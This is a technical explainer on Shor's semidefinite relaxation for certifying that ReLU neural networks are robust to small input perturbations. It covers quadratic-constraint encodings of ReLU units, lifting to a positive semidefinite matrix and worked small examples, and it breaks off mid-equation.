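# Shor's semidefinite relaxation of ReLU networks written as quadratic constraints

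## Certifying a ReLU network by solving an optimization problem

Shor's semidefinite relaxation bounds the optimum of a nonconvex quadratic problem by solving a convex problem over matrices. Since 2018 researchers have applied it to neural networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output a weighted sum of their inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Such networks can misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to notice. Failing to find such a change doesn't prove that none exists, because a better search may succeed. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) note in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* that new attacks broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference. Verification aims to prove that no change within a stated limit causes a misclassification, and the relaxation provides such proofs for some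 networks and inputs.

### The margin and its maximum

A feedforward ReLU network passes an input $x^0$ through $L$ hidden layers. Layer $i$ computes

$$x^i=\max(W^{i-1}x^{i-1}+b^{i-1},\,0),$$

where the matrix $W^{i-1}$ and the vector $b^{i-1}$ hold weights and biases fixed by training, and the maximum acts on each entry separately. The entries of $x^i$ are the layer's activations. From the last of these layers the network computes one score per class, $c_j^\top x^L$ for class $j$ (plus a constant, left out here), and it picks the class with the highest score.

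Take a clean input $\bar x$ whose true class is $\bar y$. An attacker may replace it with any $x^0$ whose coordinates each differ from those of $\bar x$ by at most $\epsilon$. These inputs form the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $\bar x$, which despite its name has the shape of a box. For a wrong class $y$, the margin is the score of $y$ minus the score of $\bar y$, so it is negative as long as the network prefers the true class. What matters is the largest margin the attacker can reach:

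$$\ell_y^\star=\max_{x^0,\dots,x^L}\ (c_y-c_{\bar y})^\top x^L$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x^i=\max(W^{i-1}x^{i-1}+b^{i-1},0)\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,L,\qquad |x^0_j-\bar x_j|\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every } j.$$

The maximization runs over all activations jointly, even though the input determines the rest, so that each ReLU has its own constraint, which a relaxation can loosen. If $\ell_y^\star<0$ for every wrong class, no input in the ball changes the decision. One of the digit classifiers that Raghunathan and colleagues test has 784 input pixels, hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units, and ten classes. Certifying a single image therefore requires nine maximizations, each over 1,134 variables.

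A much smaller network will do for illustration. It has two inputs and two hidden units,

$$z_1=\max(x_1+x_2,0),\qquad z_2=\max(x_1-x_2,0),$$

a pair that Raghunathan and colleagues also use. Let the clean input be $(0,0)$ and $\epsilon=1$, and suppose that the wrong class scores $z_1+z_2$ while the true class always scores 2.5. The sum $z_1+z_2$ is a convex function of the input, so it peaks at a corner of the box, and trying the four corners gives a maximum of 2. The largest margin is therefore $-0.5$, and the network is robust at this input. Trying corners is no general method, though. A box in 784 dimensions has $2^{784}$ of them, and once some output weights are negative the margin need not peak at a corner at all.

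### Exact answers and safe bounds

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly, and a fast algorithm for any one of these problems would yield one for all of them. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them.

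One gap concerned membership in NP, which requires a short piece of evidence for every "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues proposed to guess an input and run the network on it, but they didn't show that a suitable input with a short description exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active (passing its sum through) or inactive (returning zero). Once that pattern is fixed, only linear constraints remain, and linear programming can check in polynomial time whether they can be satisfied. The difficulty is therefore in finding the pattern, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded. Without that bound, it remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and with conditions that each restrict a single variable. A box of inputs and a threshold on the margin are conditions of this kind.

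A network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ patterns. Katz and colleagues ran their solver on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which gives up to about $2\times10^{90}$ patterns. The solver still proved several properties of these networks, because much of the search turned out to be unnecessary. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify.

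Verifiers differ in whether they trade completeness for speed. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) defines a sound and complete verifier as one that always returns the correct decision. Some of these verifiers encode each ReLU with a binary variable and pass the problem to an integer-programming solver, while others branch on the units themselves. Brown and colleagues observe that all of them ultimately rely on exhaustive search. A sound but incomplete verifier runs faster and never declares an unsafe network safe, but it may fail to confirm that a safe network is safe.

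Relaxations are incomplete methods. A relaxation loosens the constraints of the margin problem, so every point that satisfied the original constraints still satisfies the new ones. The maximum over this larger set is a number $U\ge\ell_y^\star$. If $U<0$, then $\ell_y^\star<0$, which rules out class $y$ for the whole ball. If $U\ge 0$, the bound does not settle whether some input in the ball fools the network, because the true maximum may still be negative, with a relaxation gap $U-\ell_y^\star$ large enough to make $U$ nonnegative.

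An attack gives a lower bound on $\ell_y^\star$, because any input it finds in the ball has a margin of at most $\ell_y^\star$. An input with a positive margin proves that the network is not robust on the ball. If the best attack's margin is below zero and the relaxation's bound is above zero, robustness remains undecided.

### The triangle relaxation

The simplest thing to loosen is one ReLU at a time. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, does this with three linear inequalities. Let $a$ be the weighted sum that enters a unit and $z=\max(a,0)$ its output, and suppose that $l\le a\le u$ with $l<0<u$. Over this interval the graph of the ReLU is a flat segment followed by a rising one. Its convex hull is the triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$:

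$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z\le\frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l}.$$

If $l\ge 0$ or $u\le 0$, the unit is linear on the interval and needs no relaxation. Replacing every ReLU with these inequalities turns the margin problem into a linear program.

Ehlers computes the limits $l$ and $u$ by interval arithmetic, propagating the range of each input through the layers, and then tightens them by minimizing and maximizing each node's value over the linear program, a step that can be repeated. Tighter limits make the relaxation tighter. The triangle is tallest at $a=0$, where the true output is 0 and the relaxation permits anything up to $-ul/(u-l)$. This height is 1 for limits of $\pm2$ and one half for limits of $\pm1$.

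In the small network both sums range from $-2$ to $2$, so the upper edges are $z_1\le\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+1$ and $z_2\le\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+1$. Adding them gives $z_1+z_2\le x_1+2\le 3$, and the linear program attains the value 3 at $x=(1,0)$. Its bound on the margin is therefore $3-2.5=0.5$, so the triangle relaxation cannot confirm that the network is robust, even though it is. At $x=(1,0)$ each unit outputs 1, but the relaxation allows both to equal 1.5 because, for a fixed input, it constrains each unit separately.

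Better solvers do not remove this loss. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) unified the linear-programming verifiers they knew of in one framework and used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bound it allows for ReLU networks. On image classifiers, some trained normally and others for robustness, this bound did not significantly narrow the gap between attacks and the faster verifiers already in use. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes the triangle as the limit on every fast verifier that works by propagating bounds through the network, and overcomes this limit with a tighter relaxation of the single unit. Shor's relaxation overcomes it by constraining units jointly through their products. For the small network, it bounds $z_1+z_2$ by $1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$, which puts the margin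 below $-0.08$ and certifies the input.

### Quadratic programs and positive semidefinite matrices

A quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP) maximizes a polynomial of degree at most two subject to constraints of degree at most two. One small graph serves to show both such a program and the matrices that go into relaxing it. In the maximum cut problem, one splits the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Give each vertex a sign $s_i=\pm1$ according to its group. For three vertices, each joined to the other two, the problem is

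$$\max\ \tfrac12\big[(1-s_1s_2)+(1-s_1s_3)+(1-s_2s_3)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_1^2=s_2^2=s_3^2=1.$$

An edge contributes 1 if its ends have opposite signs and 0 otherwise. Two of the three vertices must share a sign, so the optimum is 2.

Goemans and Williamson, in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming*, relax this by letting each sign become a vector $u_i$ of length 1 and each product $s_is_j$ an inner product $u_i\cdot u_j$. Ordinary signs are the special case in which all vectors lie on one line, so the new optimum can only be larger. Here the best choice is three vectors in a plane at angles of 120 degrees. Every inner product is then $-\tfrac12$ and the value is $\tfrac94$. No other choice beats it, because

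$$0\le\|u_1+u_2+u_3\|^2=3+2\,(u_1\cdot u_2+u_1\cdot u_3+u_2\cdot u_3)$$

forces the three inner products to add up to at least $-\tfrac32$. The relaxation gap is $\tfrac14$.

The inner products of these vectors fill a matrix:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A symmetric matrix $A$ is positive semidefinite, written $A\succeq0$, if $v^\top Av\ge0$ for every vector $v$. Goemans and Williamson recall that this is equivalent to all eigenvalues of $A$ being nonnegative, and also to $A=B^\top B$ for some matrix $B$. The columns of $B$ are called Gram vectors of $A$, and their inner products are the entries of $A$. In the example, the eigenvalues are $\tfrac32$, $\tfrac32$ and $0$, and the vectors $(1,0)$, $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2)$ and $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}2)$ are Gram vectors.

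So one can optimize over the entries of a matrix instead of the vectors, as long as the matrix is required to be positive semidefinite. Without this requirement, one could replace every $-\tfrac12$ with $-1$ and the objective would be 3, as if all three edges were cut. But with $v=(1,1,1)$ the new matrix gives $v^\top Av=3-6=-3$, so it is not positive semidefinite and no vectors produce it. A semidefinite program is a problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and a positive semidefinite matrix as its unknown. Under mild conditions, algorithms solve such programs to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

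The Schur complement is a test for positive semidefiniteness that works by eliminating a block. For a number $\alpha>0$,

$$\begin{pmatrix}\alpha&b^\top\\b&C\end{pmatrix}\succeq0\quad\text{if and only if}\quad C-\tfrac1\alpha\,bb^\top\succeq0,$$

and the matrix on the right is the Schur complement of $\alpha$. Eliminating the top left entry of $A$ leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&\tfrac14\\\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac34&-\tfrac34\\-\tfrac34&\tfrac34\end{pmatrix},$$

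whose eigenvalues are $\tfrac32$ and 0, so $A$ passes.

The important case for networks is a matrix whose top-left entry is 1. Let $x$ be a variable and let $X$ stand in for its square. The matrix with rows $(1,x)$ and $(x,X)$ is positive semidefinite exactly when $X\ge x^2$. When $x=\tfrac12$, this condition allows $X=1$, although the true square is $\tfrac14$, but rules out $X=\tfrac15$. In terms of Gram vectors, a unit vector $e$ represents the constant 1 and a vector $u$ represents the variable, with $x=e\cdot u$ and $X=u\cdot u$. For example, $e=(1,0)$ and $u=(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2)$ give $x=\tfrac12$ and $X=1$. The surplus $X-x^2$, here $\tfrac34$, is the squared length of the component of $u$ perpendicular to $e$, so it is zero only when $u$ is a multiple of $e$. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) uses the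 same geometric interpretation for QCQPs with any number of variables.

### From Shor's bound to neural networks

Fujie and Kojima (1996), in *Semidefinite Programming Relaxation for Nonconvex Quadratic Programs*, trace semidefinite relaxation to László Lovász's 1979 work on stable sets, which are sets of vertices with no edge between any two. Naum Shor treated general nonconvex quadratic problems in papers of 1987 and 1990. To get his bound, he weights the constraints by Lagrange multipliers, adds them to the objective, and searches for the best constant that bounds the resulting quadratic everywhere. Fujie and Kojima show that this search and the relaxation over positive semidefinite matrices are dual to each other, and that they give the same value under a condition on the interior of the feasible set.

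In 1995 Goemans and Williamson proved a limit on how loose such a bound can be for the maximum cut problem with nonnegative edge weights. Separating the relaxation's optimal vectors with a random hyperplane gives a cut whose expected weight is at least 0.87856 times the relaxation's value, so the maximum cut is at least that fraction of the bound. Their proof relies on the nonnegative weights and on variables that equal $\pm1$. A ReLU network has neither, so the 0.87856 guarantee does not apply to it.

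Brown and colleagues credit Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang with being the first, in 2018, to represent ReLUs by a quadratic constraint and relax the resulting problem to a semidefinite program. The three had already published a different semidefinite bound, limited to networks with one hidden layer. The new bound handles any number of layers and uses the fact that a few linear and quadratic constraints describe a ReLU exactly.

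## Rewriting ReLU layers as quadratic constraints

The equation $z=\max(a,0)$ is not polynomial, so it cannot enter a QCQP directly. Raghunathan and colleagues replace it with two linear constraints and one quadratic constraint:

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z(z-a)=0.$$

The constraints $z\ge0$, $z\ge a$ and $z(z-a)=0$ hold exactly when $z=\max(a,0)$. If $z$ is the maximum, it is at least 0 and at least $a$, and it equals one of the two, so $z(z-a)=0$. Conversely, if the three constraints hold, then $z$ is either 0 or $a$ by the equation and at least as large as both by the inequalities, so it is the maximum.

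The two linear constraints are also the lower edges of the triangle relaxation. The quadratic equation replaces the upper edge and, unlike that edge, needs no bounds on $a$. In the small network, both sums equal 1 at $(1,0)$, where the triangle allowed outputs of 1.5. The quadratic equation excludes these outputs because $1.5\times(1.5-1)=0.75$, not 0.

Without the linear constraints, the quadratic equation would allow each unit's output $z$ to be either 0 or $a$. This can make the network's maximum output too large when an output weight is negative. For a single unit with $a$ between $-1$ and 1, the largest value of $-z$ should be 0, but the quadratic equation alone allows $z=a=-1$, which raises it to 1. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) omits the linear constraints to build a deliberately looser relaxation and compares it with the usual one.

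Quadratic constraints cannot replace the linear ones if every term has degree two, no matter how many are added. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, derived a complete set of such constraints for a layer of ReLUs and proved that exactly two functions satisfy all of them, the ReLU and its flipped version, $\min(a,0)$. Both satisfy them because a quadratic form has the same value at $(a,z)$ and $(-a,-z)$, and this change of signs turns the graph of one function into the graph of the other. The linear constraint $z\ge0$ rules out the flipped version, which is negative when $a<0$.

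The same proof covers leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative sums by a small slope instead of returning zero. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, encode $z=\max(\alpha a,\beta a)$ as

$$z\ge\alpha a,\qquad z\ge\beta a,\qquad (z-\alpha a)(z-\beta a)=0.$$

The ordinary ReLU has $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$, and a leaky ReLU might have $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=1$. For this leaky ReLU at $a=-2$, the equation allows $-0.2$ and $-2$, and the inequalities rule out $-2$. The constraints are exact only because the function is a maximum of two linear pieces. Brown and colleagues explain that, for other activation functions, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues uses general properties such as monotonicity and bounded slope. The function satisfies the resulting constraints, but they don't determine its output.

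### Boxes and balls of inputs

The attacker's limits on each input coordinate, $l\le x\le u$, are already linear, but Raghunathan and colleagues write them as

$$(x-l)(x-u)\le0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad x^2\le(l+u)\,x-lu.$$

The bounds $l\le x\le u$ are equivalent to the quadratic constraint $(x-l)(x-u)\le0$. The product is negative or zero only if the factors have opposite signs or one of them is zero, and since $x-l$ is never smaller than $x-u$, this requires $x-l\ge0$ and $x-u\le0$. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, $l=\bar x-\epsilon$ and $u=\bar x+\epsilon$, so the constraint becomes $(x-\bar x)^2\le\epsilon^2$. For example, if a pixel has clean value 0.3 and $\epsilon=0.1$, the constraint is $x^2\le0.6x-0.08$.

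Replacing $l\le x\le u$ with $x^2\le(l+u)x-lu$ doesn't change the exact problem, but it matters in the relaxation, where a separate variable $X$ replaces $x^2$. The linear bounds don't limit $X$, while the quadratic constraint becomes $X\le(l+u)x-lu$. Without a limit on $X$, the relaxed output can be unbounded even for one ReLU with $a=x$. For example, take the Gram vectors $(1,0)$ for the constant 1, $(0,2t)$ for $x$ and $(t,t)$ for $z$. They give $x=0$ and $z=t$, and the entries for $z^2$ and $xz$ both equal $2t^2$, so all three ReLU constraints hold for any $t\ge0$. The quadratic constraint prevents $z$ from growing without bound because it limits $X=4t^2$. It also makes the linear bounds unnecessary, since the relaxation ensures $X\ge x^2$ and the two inequalities together imply $x^2\le(l+u)x-lu$.

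An attacker may instead have a budget for the total change, measured by Euclidean distance. The permitted inputs then form an $\ell_2$ ball of some radius $\rho$, and one quadratic constraint describes it:

$$\|x\|^2-2\bar x^\top x+\|\bar x\|^2\le\rho^2.$$

Raghunathan and colleagues note that their method works for any input set that can be written as linear and quadratic constraints, and that changing the set affects only the constraints on the input layer.

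A verifier loses precision if it first encloses the ball in a box, and describing the ball directly avoids this. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that in $n$ dimensions the corners of the smallest such box lie at distance $\sqrt n\,\rho$ from the center. For an image of 784 pixels, that is 28 times the attacker's budget $\rho$.

### The program for a whole network

For a layer, the constraints apply to each unit separately. Let $\odot$ denote multiplication entry by entry. Substituting the weighted sums for $a$ in every layer turns the margin problem into

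$$\begin{aligned}
\ell_y^\star=\max_{x^0,\dots,x^L}\quad &(c_y-c_{\bar y})^\top x^L\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x^i\ge0,\qquad x^i\ge W^{i-1}x^{i-1}+b^{i-1},\\
& x^i\odot\big(x^i-W^{i-1}x^{i-1}-b^{i-1}\big)=0\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,L,\\
& x^0\odot x^0\le(l+u)\odot x^0-l\odot u.
\end{aligned}$$

Raghunathan and colleagues leave out the biases when they present the program but include them in their experiments. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) writes them out as above. They cause no difficulty, as the quadratic equation for one unit $j$ shows when expanded:

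$$(x^i_j)^2=\sum_k W^{i-1}_{jk}\,x^{i-1}_k x^i_j+b^{i-1}_j x^i_j.$$

The bias adds only a linear term. Every product on the right multiplies a unit's activation by one from the previous layer. Because the hidden activations are separate variables, the constraints have degree at most two, however deep the network is.

The digit classifier has layers of 784, 200, 100, 50 and 10 units. Its ten output scores are linear in the last hidden layer, so they need no variables.

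| Part of the QCQP | Number |
|---|---|
| Input variables | 784 |
| Hidden activations | 200 + 100 + 50 = 350 |
| All variables | 1,134 |
| Linear inequalities for the ReLUs | 700 |
| Quadratic equations for the ReLUs | 350 |
| Quadratic inequalities for the input box | 784 |
| All constraints | 1,834 |

If the input set is an $\ell_2$ ball instead of a box, a single inequality replaces the 784 input inequalities. Only the program's objective changes across the nine wrong classes.

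The constraints contain 1,134 squares and $784\cdot200+200\cdot100+100\cdot50=181,800$ products of units in adjacent layers. These are 182,934 of the 643,545 possible squares and pairwise products of the 1,134 variables. No constraint contains a product of two units in the same layer or two or more layers apart.

Other verification problems can use the same constraints. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) seeks the smallest input change that makes a wrong class score as high as the true one. The objective is the squared distance from the clean input, which is quadratic, and the margin becomes a linear constraint. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) bound the squared error of a network that reconstructs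 images. A QCQP can express this quadratic objective exactly, whereas a linear program would have to relax it as well as the ReLUs.

The QCQP is exact. It has the same feasible activations and the same maximum as the original margin problem, so it is just as hard to solve. For the small network, it gives a largest margin of $-0.5$. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) starts from the same exact program for one hidden layer but relaxes it with a different class of convex constraints.

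The difficulty comes from the 350 equations, since the linear inequalities and the input box are convex. The pairs $(a,z)=(-1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ both satisfy $z(z-a)=0$, but at their midpoint $(0,\tfrac12)$ the left side equals $\tfrac14$. Replacing each square and each product with a new variable makes every constraint linear except the requirement that the new variables equal the products they stand for, which then contains all the nonconvexity. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness* (2021) observes that the problem remains equivalent to the original as long as it keeps this requirement.

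### Equality or inequality

Zhang, like Dathathri and colleagues, writes $z(z-a)\le0$, while Raghunathan and colleagues use an equality. The two forms are equivalent in the QCQP because the linear constraints make both $z$ and $z-a$ nonnegative, so their product can satisfy the inequality only if it is zero.

That argument multiplies two constraints, and it fails once separate variables replace the products. Write $A$, $Y$ and $Z$ for the variables that stand in for $a^2$, $az$ and $z^2$. The equation becomes $Z=Y$ and the inequality becomes $Z\le Y$. The relaxation requires that

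$$\begin{pmatrix}1&a&z\\a&A&Y\\z&Y&Z\end{pmatrix}\succeq0,$$

but $z\ge0$ and $z\ge a$ concern only the first row and column and do not imply $Z\ge Y$. For example, the Gram vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ give $a=0$, $z=\tfrac12$, $A=4$, $Y=1$ and $Z=\tfrac12$. All the constraints of the inequality form hold, yet $Z$ is smaller than $Y$. The inequality form therefore admits matrices that the equality form excludes.

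Its bound is still the same if nothing else limits $Z$. In the example, we can raise $Z$ from $\tfrac12$ to 1 without changing any other entry. This adds $\tfrac12v_3^2$ to the matrix's quadratic form for any vector $v$, so the matrix stays positive semidefinite. Equivalently, the Gram vector for $z$ gains a component perpendicular to all the other Gram vectors, which lengthens it without changing its inner products with them. Now $Z=Y$, and the objective is unchanged because it depends on $z$ and not on $Z$.

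The same repair works in deep networks. The next layer's constraints contain products of $z$ with that layer's activations, but not $z^2$, so one can raise the diagonal entry of every hidden unit independently. Every matrix feasible for the inequality form therefore corresponds to one feasible for the equality form with the same objective value. Conversely, any matrix feasible for the equality form is also feasible for the inequality form, because $Z=Y$ implies $Z\le Y$, so the two maxima are equal.

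Most versions of the relaxation include limits on hidden units, which can exclude the repaired matrix. Suppose $a$ ranges from $-3$ to 1.5, so that $z$ lies between 0 and 1.5. Written like the input box, this limit on $z$ becomes $Z\le1.5z$. At $z=\tfrac12$ it requires $Z\le0.75$, which allows the matrix with $Z=\tfrac12$ but not the repaired one with $Z=1$. The inequality form then has more feasible matrices than the equality form, so its bound may be higher but never lower.

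Raghunathan and colleagues impose such limits on every layer that feeds another ReLU layer, but not on the last hidden layer, so the two forms of their program always agree when there is only one hidden layer. Dathathri and colleagues prove that their own bound equals that of the 2018 program if both use the same quadratic constraints. Their result therefore doesn't settle whether replacing the equation with an inequality is harmless when hidden units have limits. In one of Zhang's problems, the network's output must lie within a given distance of a target. This also restricts $Z$, so the repair can fail even for a single unit.

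### Positive and negative parts

Brown and colleagues encode the ReLU by splitting its input into a positive part $u$ and a negative part $v$, where $u$ no longer denotes an upper limit:

$$a=u-v,\qquad u\ge0,\qquad v\ge0,\qquad uv=0.$$

Another encoding writes the input as $a=u-v$, with $u\ge0$, $v\ge0$ and $uv=0$, and the output as $z=u$. An input of 3 gives $u=3$ and $v=0$, while an input of $-2$ gives $u=0$ and $v=2$. Without the condition $uv=0$, an input of 3 could also be split into $u=5$ and $v=2$, and the unit would output 5. This encoding is equivalent to the earlier one because substituting $u=z$ and $v=z-a$ turns $z\ge0$, $z\ge a$ and $z(z-a)=0$ into $u\ge0$, $v\ge0$ and $uv=0$.

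For a whole network, with $u^i$ and $v^i$ holding the parts of layer $i$, the constraints read

$$u^i-v^i=W^{i-1}u^{i-1}+b^{i-1},\qquad u^i\ge0,\qquad v^i\ge0,\qquad u^i\odot v^i=0,$$

where $u^0$ here means the input $x^0$. All weights now appear in linear equations, and each ReLU contributes a single product. The digit classifier has 1,484 variables in this form, since each hidden unit needs two, but its ReLU constraints contain only 350 products instead of 181,800 products and 350 squares. Brown and colleagues also split the inputs, which adds another 784 variables.

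Chiu and colleagues use the split to bound $c^\top\max(x,0)-g^\top x$ from below over an $\ell_2$ ball, a step in the construction of their verifier. With $x=u-v$, the expression becomes $c^\top u-g^\top(u-v)$, which is linear. The ball constraint simplifies as well. Expanding $\|u-v\|^2$ gives $\|u\|^2-2u^\top v+\|v\|^2$, and the middle term vanishes because $u\odot v=0$. What remains is

$$\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2-2(u-v)^\top\bar x\le\rho^2-\|\bar x\|^2,$$

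in which no product of two different variables occurs. Only after this exact step do they relax the problem.

The absolute value gives yet another encoding. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) starts from $\max(a,0)=\tfrac12(a+|a|)$ and introduces a variable $r$ for $|a|$. The linear constraints $r\ge a$ and $r\ge-a$ ensure that $r\ge|a|$, and $r^2\le a^2$ supplies the opposite inequality. Since $r=u+v$ and $a=u-v$, the three encodings contain the same nonconvex expression up to a factor:

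$$r^2-a^2=4uv=4z(z-a).$$

Equivalent encodings can lead to different relaxations. If $v$ is just an abbreviation for $z-a$, the products with $v$ follow from those with $z$ and $a$, so the split doesn't change the relaxation. If $v$ is a separate variable, the linear equation $a=u-v$ fixes its value but not its products, and the relaxation needs further constraints to tie those products to the rest of the network. Similarly, the absolute-value encoding includes a linear upper limit on $r$ because this limit can tighten the semidefinite relaxation, even though $r^2\le a^2$ makes it redundant in the exact problem.

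## Lifting to a matrix and dropping the rank condition

Shor's relaxation applies to any QCQP, whether or not it describes a network. Take the problem

$$\max_x\ f_0(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_i(x)\le0\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,k,\qquad f_i(x)=x^\top Q_ix+q_i^\top x+r_i,$$

with $n$ variables and symmetric matrices $Q_i$. A quadratic equation enters as two inequalities. The nonlinear terms are all products of two variables, and each function adds them up with fixed weights:

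$$x^\top Q_ix=\sum_{j,k}(Q_i)_{jk}\,x_jx_k=\operatorname{tr}(Q_iX),\qquad X=xx^\top,$$

where the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If $X$ becomes a variable in its own right, the objective and all $k$ constraints are linear in $x$ and $X$. What remains nonconvex is the equation $X=xx^\top$. Park and Boyd (2017), in *General Heuristics for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming*, call this step lifting, because it moves a problem with $n$ variables into a space of $n^2+n$ dimensions.

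The relaxation then weakens $X=xx^\top$ to $X-xx^\top\succeq0$. By the Schur complement, this is the same as requiring that the lifted matrix be positive semidefinite:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&x^\top\\x&X\end{pmatrix}\succeq0.$$

The original equation $X=xx^\top$ holds exactly when $P$ has rank one. If it holds, then $P=vv^\top$ with $v=(1,x)$. Conversely, a positive semidefinite matrix of rank one has the form $vv^\top$, and the 1 in its corner forces the first entry of $v$ to be 1 or $-1$. Changing the sign of $v$ leaves $vv^\top$ as it was, so one can always take $v=(1,x)$. Dropping the condition that $P$ have rank one is the step that gives what *A convex relaxation to compute the nearest structured rank deficient matrix* (2019) calls the Shor relaxation:

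$$\max_{x,X}\ \operatorname{tr}(Q_0X)+q_0^\top x+r_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad\operatorname{tr}(Q_iX)+q_i^\top x+r_i\le0\ \text{ for all } i,\qquad P\succeq0.$$

Its optimum is an upper bound on the QCQP's, because every feasible $x$ gives a feasible pair $(x,xx^\top)$ with the same objective value.

Lifting does not weaken convex constraints. If $Q_i\succeq0$, then $X-xx^\top\succeq0$ implies $\operatorname{tr}(Q_iX)\ge x^\top Q_ix$, so any $x$ that satisfies the lifted constraint also satisfies the original one. Park and Boyd prove this and conclude that the relaxation is exact whenever the whole problem is convex. In the network's QCQP, the linear inequalities and the input box are convex, so the input part of $x$ in any feasible matrix is an input the attacker could choose. Any relaxation gap therefore comes from the ReLU equations.

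Park and Boyd also interpret the relaxation probabilistically. Let $\xi$ be a random vector with mean $x$ and covariance matrix $X-xx^\top$. The average of $f_i(\xi)$ is $\operatorname{tr}(Q_iX)+q_i^\top x+r_i$, so the relaxed problem maximizes the average objective over random vectors that need to satisfy each constraint only on average. In the rank-one case, $X=xx^\top$, so the covariance is zero and $\xi$ always equals $x$.

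### The program for one hidden layer

Consider a network with $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden units, $z=\max(Wx,0)$, and write $c=c_y-c_{\bar y}$ for the weights of the margin. Raghunathan and colleagues stack the constant, the inputs and the activations into one vector and label the blocks of the lifted matrix by the products they stand for:

$$v=\begin{pmatrix}1\\x\\z\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}P[1]&P[x^\top]&P[z^\top]\\P[x]&P[xx^\top]&P[xz^\top]\\P[z]&P[zx^\top]&P[zz^\top]\end{pmatrix}.$$

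If $P=vv^\top$, then $P[z]$ is $z$ itself and $P[xz^\top]$ holds every product of an input and an activation. The QCQP in terms of $P$ reads

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_P\quad& c^\top P[z]\\
\text{subject to}\quad& P[z]\ge0,\qquad P[z]\ge W\,P[x],\\
&\operatorname{diag}(P[zz^\top])=\operatorname{diag}(W\,P[xz^\top]),\\
&\operatorname{diag}(P[xx^\top])\le(l+u)\odot P[x]-l\odot u,\\
&P[1]=1,\qquad P\succeq0,\qquad\operatorname{rank}(P)=1,
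\end{aligned}$$

where $\operatorname{diag}$ picks out a matrix's diagonal. Line by line, these are the linear ReLU constraints, the ReLU equations, the input box and the conditions that tie $P$ to a vector. For unit $i$, the ReLU equation says that $P[z_i^2]=\sum_jW_{ij}P[x_jz_i]$. As *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* points out, the rank condition is the only nonconvex constraint. Deleting it leaves the Shor relaxation.

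For the small network with $z_1=\max(x_1+x_2,0)$, $z_2=\max(x_1-x_2,0)$ and both inputs in $[-1,1]$, the matrix has five rows. The constraints on its quadratic entries are

$$P[z_1^2]=P[x_1z_1]+P[x_2z_1],\qquad P[z_2^2]=P[x_1z_2]-P[x_2z_2],\qquad P[x_1^2]\le1,\qquad P[x_2^2]\le1.$$

The entries for $x_1x_2$ and $z_1z_2$ appear in none of the linear constraints. They affect the relaxation only through $P\succeq0$, which restricts the values they can take together with the other entries.

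Rank-one matrices do not form a convex set. If two inputs produce the matrices $vv^\top$ and $ww^\top$, their average usually has rank two, but it satisfies all the other constraints, which are linear or semidefinite. Because the objective is also linear, the margin of an average of true runs of the network is at most the largest margin among those runs, so these averages do not create a gap. A gap can arise only because the relaxation also allows matrices that are not averages of true runs.

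### Several layers

A deeper network needs a longer vector, $v=(1,x^0,x^1,\dots,x^L)$, and the same constraints for each layer in turn. With biases included, the relaxation is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_P\quad&(c_y-c_{\bar y})^\top P[x^L]\\
\text{subject to, for } i=1,\dots,L:\quad&P[x^i]\ge0,\qquad P[x^i]\ge W^{i-1}P[x^{i-1}]+b^{i-1},\\
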